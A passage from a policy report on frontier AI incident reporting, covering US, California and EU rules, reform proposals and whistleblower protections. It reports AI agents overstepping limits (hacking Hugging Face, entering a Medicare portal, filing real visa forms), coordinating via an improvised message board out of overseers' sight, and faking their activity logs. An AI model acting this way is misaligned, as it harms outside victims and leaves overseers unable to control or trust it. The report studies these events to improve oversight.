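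The delay made little difference to the 2026 cases. OpenAI and Anthropic were running most of the agents themselves, in training or tests, so there was usually no separate deployer to report anything.

### Washington's mandate without a statute

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report incidents of this kind. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately. It called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

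The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safety rules). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

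The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition than the states'. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a "control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and this undermines the limits or safeguards its operator has set. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

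The table applies the two definitions to the 2026 incidents and, in the last row, to an invented case.

| Event | State critical safety incident? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use an improvised message board, May | Probably not | Yes, or at least a near miss |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, July | Doubtful | Yes |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal, June | Almost certainly not | Yes |
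| Agent files real visa forms, May and August | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| A user tricks a model into misbehaving, but nobody is hurt | No | No, because someone instructed it |

Under the federal definition, OpenAI could have sent a first report in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the guidance is voluntary, and the developer still decides whether an action was significant. The agencies also advise developers to set up channels for receiving incident reports from affected outsiders, so victims' reports would go to the developer first.

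On 12 November, federal task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to an anonymous official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The proposal follows Kaplow and Shavell's logic of lighter penalties for those who come forward, but it wouldn't protect companies from victims' lawsuits. Emil Michael has also threatened export controls against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

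In early December, six companies agreed to dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal safety teams. The pledges remain voluntary, and the published list does not include a duty to report incidents, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Developers may also wonder who will read their reports. Part of the federal guidance came from a Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Pilots distrusted the FAA's first reporting programme partly because of how they believed the agency had used their data. A developer that expects a report to be used against it politically has a similar reason to say as little as possible.

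Federal guidance could still gain legal force through California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead, and failing to meet its standards would violate SB 53. The developer might no longer have to report to California, so the choice could also change who learns of an incident first.

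### The case for narrow and confidential reporting

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state doesn't mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit makes sense because a rule that covered every unexpected connection could bury a state office in reports, much as Takáts's banks bury the authorities when fines are too high. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found millions with signs of internet access, but only four incidents of the kind it was looking for.

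This supports having a filter, but not necessarily one that requires injuries. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would hear about mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage anyway, so reports on them would add little. They also argue that a light reporting duty can reasonably cover more events, and California's is very light. Judging by the cases developers have disclosed, requiring a few sentences about every confirmed break-in by an AI agent would have produced dozens of reports in 2026, few enough for an office to read easily.

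Confidentiality has a stronger justification. A full report on the Hugging Face attack would have described a software flaw that nobody outside OpenAI and the software's maker knew about, and publishing it could have helped other attackers. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law. It also exempts reports from protected employees and developers' regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

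But secrecy also prevents other people from noticing what officials have missed. The FDA's hidden summaries kept surgeons from learning about stapler malfunctions that the agency already had on file. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts were able to raise many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack only because the companies had published accounts of it. They also criticise some state laws for restricting how officials share what they learn about internal use. If a summary of internal use described worrying behaviour, federal officials might never see it.

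### No public record so far

No government appears to have published an official record of the reports it has received under these rules. California's Office of Emergency Services must start sending the legislature and governor an annual report from 1 January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised totals for critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The totals will exclude events below the threshold and reports from the public that nobody reviewed.

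A total of zero would be ambiguous, for the reason Bauer-Kahan gave. A positive total may also be hard to use, because it won't identify the developers. The totals would be more informative if the office also published how many reports came from the public, how many it rejected as below the threshold, and how often a member of the public reported an incident that the developer hadn't.

The EU AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives, and it places officials under a duty of confidentiality. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, describes how to sort incoming information about incidents as a question California has yet to settle. For now, the most detailed public record of frontier AI incidents consists mainly of what developers have chosen to publish.

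## Proposed routes for frontier AI reports and the evidence for each

Reformers want governments to hear about more AI incidents, and to hear about them from sources besides the developer. They have proposed lower reporting thresholds, direct channels for victims and researchers, a neutral body to receive reports, compulsory investigations, evaluators inside the companies and better protection for staff. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on frontier AI for long enough to judge them, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

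### Why developers want to hear first

Regulators depend on AI developers even more than on device makers. A nurse can describe how a pump stopped, and the hospital can keep the pump for an independent engineer to test. When an agent filed visa applications on the State Department's website, only Anthropic had the agent's instructions and the transcript of what it did. Even a regulator that heard about such an event first would need the developer to explain it.

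Most of the developers' other arguments come from the Frontier Model Forum. It warns that broad mandates would make serious reports hard to find, and argues that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports impossible to compare. It also points out that requiring reports doesn't give officials the staff or procedures to act on them. NHTSA had this problem when only one person screened its complaints.

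Reports may also contain details that attackers could use. In March 2025, the Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in the first year, but gives no examples.

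Liability is the other concern. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. A company could also avoid searching its own transcripts for the same reason, since nobody can accuse it of hiding incidents it never found. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer details face more scrutiny than those that don't.

These are good reasons to tell the developer quickly, keep technical details confidential and write precise rules, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide when officials are told. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised to Australia for its handling of the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini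 model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

### Near misses and events inside the company

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would still file the reports, but they could no longer withhold an event because nobody was hurt or because the model was unreleased.

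Internal use matters because companies run their most capable models themselves before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

Arnold and Llerena would base the threshold on what officials could learn from an event. A developer would report an event if it was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in May would probably have qualified. But the developer would have to judge what counts as unexpected. NHTSA's crash order relies on observable facts instead, and an AI rule could do the same, for example by requiring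 a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's system without permission.

The near misses before Flight 514 and Three Mile Island show why such events are worth collecting. But regulators already knew about both problems, so a lower reporting threshold would not have given other operators a useful warning. GovAI also wants developers to plan fixes, regulators to follow up on them, and the industry to learn from incidents. This comes closer to what was missing in the 1970s.

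Critics worry about the volume of reports. In *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that overly broad requirements could burden developers and produce little of value. The same article describes a compromise in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but could choose whether to report near misses. Reporting would have been voluntary for most of the known 2026 incidents, so this compromise would have changed little.

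Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden by letting companies report many events periodically, in anonymous or combined form. This could lose important information, since many of the device industry's summaries left out what had gone wrong. A short individual notice for each confirmed intrusion, with periodic totals for lesser events, would keep more useful detail.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would instead write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Unless Congress also rewrote the definition of a critical safety incident, the threshold that officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet would apply nationwide, and no state could lower it.

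### Direct channels for researchers, victims and deployers

A researcher who finds a trick that defeats several companies' safety rules currently has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many researchers didn't know which systems existed. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects them all.

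Their alternative is a single form with six required fields. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter can download the finished report or send it in parallel to any combination of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

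This approach has some support from software security, where CERT/CC has long coordinated reports of flaws that affect several vendors. But Longpre and colleagues have tested their form only in trial sessions and consultations, so nobody knows whether it will increase reporting. The form also doesn't produce reports in the format that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require. The team stores no reports centrally, to avoid creating a target for attackers, but the recipients will still have copies.

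Researchers may stay silent if testing a model could get them sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for people who test in good faith under published rules, disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. It would protect only those who could show they had met these conditions. Developers could promise much the same protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

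Victims and deployers also need a route, because developers can't see every incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the maker of an open-weight model often can't observe what happens when other people run it. They want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of organisations that deploy a system. They would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, as well as by the computing power used to train its model.

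Some evidence suggests that people notice incidents that automated monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. However, customers probably notice a failing cloud service more easily than an agent quietly reading files. Experience with reporting drug side effects also suggests that a voluntary channel would miss most incidents.

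### Finding out whose agent it was

A direct channel works much better if someone can trace an AI agent to its developer. A patient can usually read the maker's name on a pump, but the victim of an AI agent may see only a network address or a strange form submission. Connecting the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI took nine days, and the State Department had no reason to look for a developer. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution.

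One way to do this is to have agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. With an identifier on the visa forms, the State Department would have known whom to call in May. But an agent that breaks out of its test environment may also drop its identifier, and a criminal could forge one.

Developers could also record every outside connection their agents make, using equipment the agents can't alter. A victim would send a regulator the time and address of the intrusion, and the regulator would ask each developer to search its records. This doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, but the victim has to notice the intrusion. It also misses open-weight models running on other people's computers. Cloud companies might help with those, since they know who rented a machine, but they couldn't help if the attacker owned the hardware.

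### A neutral recipient with limited immunity

In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) asks Congress to create a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. If the hub had no power to punish and removed names from reports, it would resemble NASA's aviation reporting system, which succeeded where the regulator's own programme had failed.

Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have written any given report, but only a few companies train frontier models. An account of hundreds of agents attacking a model-hosting company would point to OpenAI even if the report didn't name it. The hub could hide which employee had reported if enough people knew about the event. The hub would also depend on every major developer taking part, but most American railroads declined to join a similar scheme.

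Immunity would also work differently. The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources, but an AI developer may hold all the evidence, so a rule against using its report could amount to full immunity. The law could avoid this by protecting the report but leaving the underlying logs open to investigators and courts. That would make the safe harbour less attractive to developers, but victims would still have a way to prove their case.

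*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes a kind of bond, in which a developer might, for example, pay in $100 million and get back $20 million a year for five years if it participated in good faith. But officials would need some way to check for hidden incidents before returning the money.

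GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which is sensible given how little evidence there is. A pilot could record how often officials first heard of an incident from the developer and how often from someone else. If developers reported more but officials still first heard of at least as many incidents from someone else, the extra reports might be mostly trivial.

### Independent investigations and the duty to keep records

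After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which questions outsiders could examine. GovAI wants compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In a July coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the Trump administration to investigate the attack with the help of independent auditors, but praised OpenAI for reporting the incident diligently.

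An investigator as free as those who looked into Flight 514 and Three Mile Island could have examined what OpenAI knew in May. Outside researchers have suggested that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked a German website, and Senator Blumenthal asked when the company learned that the agents might have used other sites to coordinate (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

Voluntary cooperation hasn't satisfied legislators. In a September letter, Rep. Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

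Developers can reasonably object that an outside inquiry might distract the people trying to contain an attack and spread secrets. Both problems are manageable if the first step is only to preserve the evidence, and investigators arrive once the danger has passed and work under confidentiality rules. But somebody other than the developer would have to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate, or the developer would regain control of the route.

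An investigation depends on the records that survive. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping both technical and organisational context. For the Hugging Face attack, the technical context would include the agents' instructions, permissions and actions. The organisational context would include who saw each alert and who decided that testing should resume on 7 July, a decision that transcripts alone would not explain.

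Keeping all logs raises privacy problems, because logs of public use contain people's conversations, and removing names doesn't always prevent identification. Most of the known 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, which involve few such conversations. A law could therefore require developers to keep full records of those runs for several years but let them delete customers' chats sooner.

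The agents' own accounts may also be unreliable. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, can give them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise this. OpenAI's agents reportedly faked parts of their activity logs. At least one copy of the records therefore needs to be somewhere the agents can't write to.

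### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could see an incident before the developer decides how to describe it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

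Non-public material has changed an outside reviewer's judgement in at least one case. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

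Redactions can also be harmless. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft from an earlier review, and that its conclusions hadn't changed. Readers can't check that the conclusions stayed the same, but they know roughly what was removed.

Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work for the government and report to it. METR, however, works inside Anthropic by agreement, and a review published months later is no substitute for telling a regulator about an incident the week it happens. Legislators could require developers to admit evaluators and require the evaluators to report serious incidents to regulators.

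The study of Italian banks gives some support for closer inspection, but Tirole's warning about long relationships also applies to embedded evaluators. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce that risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

### Staff who report

Employees are often the only people who can see a problem before it leaves the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about warnings from two OpenAI employees. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that the employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If so, the warning stopped inside the company,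 as Bert Dunn's did at Babcock & Wilcox.

Whistleblower laws influence whether employees tell a manager or an official first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who report to the SEC. The ban therefore didn't protect Paul Somers, whose company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law but before he told the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect employees of listed companies who report internally, but it gives them less time to complain and smaller awards.

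British law can push staff to report to their employer first. An employment lawyer quoted in *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole* said that employees who told their employer about dangerous uses of AI would have protection, but those who went first to the government's technology department might not. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects staff whether they report internally first or go straight to the authorities, though it requires governments to encourage internal reporting when the employer can deal with the problem and the employee doesn't fear retaliation.

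| Law | Employee who tells only a manager | Employee who goes straight to officials |
|---|---|---|
| US Dodd-Frank Act | Not protected | Protected, if they tell the SEC |
| UK law, as the lawyer described it | Protected | Possibly not, if they tell the technology department |
| EU whistleblower directive | Protected | Protected |
| California's SB 53 | Protected, if their job is to deal with critical safety risks | Protected, on the same condition |

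The EU's approach seems best suited to AI, because a manager can stop a dangerous test within minutes but may also want it to continue. California's condition is a serious weakness. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while fixing a server might have no protection under SB 53.

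Companies also have legitimate secrets, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to separate disputes over secrets from disputes over safety. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

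The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had taken part in the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

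The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages would make it hard for OpenAI to check what its staff had shared, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. Whatever the reason for the firings, the researchers fear that colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly about safety. That would weaken the embedded evaluators too, since they rely on staff to tell them where to look.

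Whistleblower laws may offer little help in a dispute like this, because METR and Redwood are not government agencies. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, asking for an anonymous way to contact a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If the law named approved evaluators as protected recipients and set rules for handling secrets, employees would know before speaking to an evaluator whether the company could punish them.
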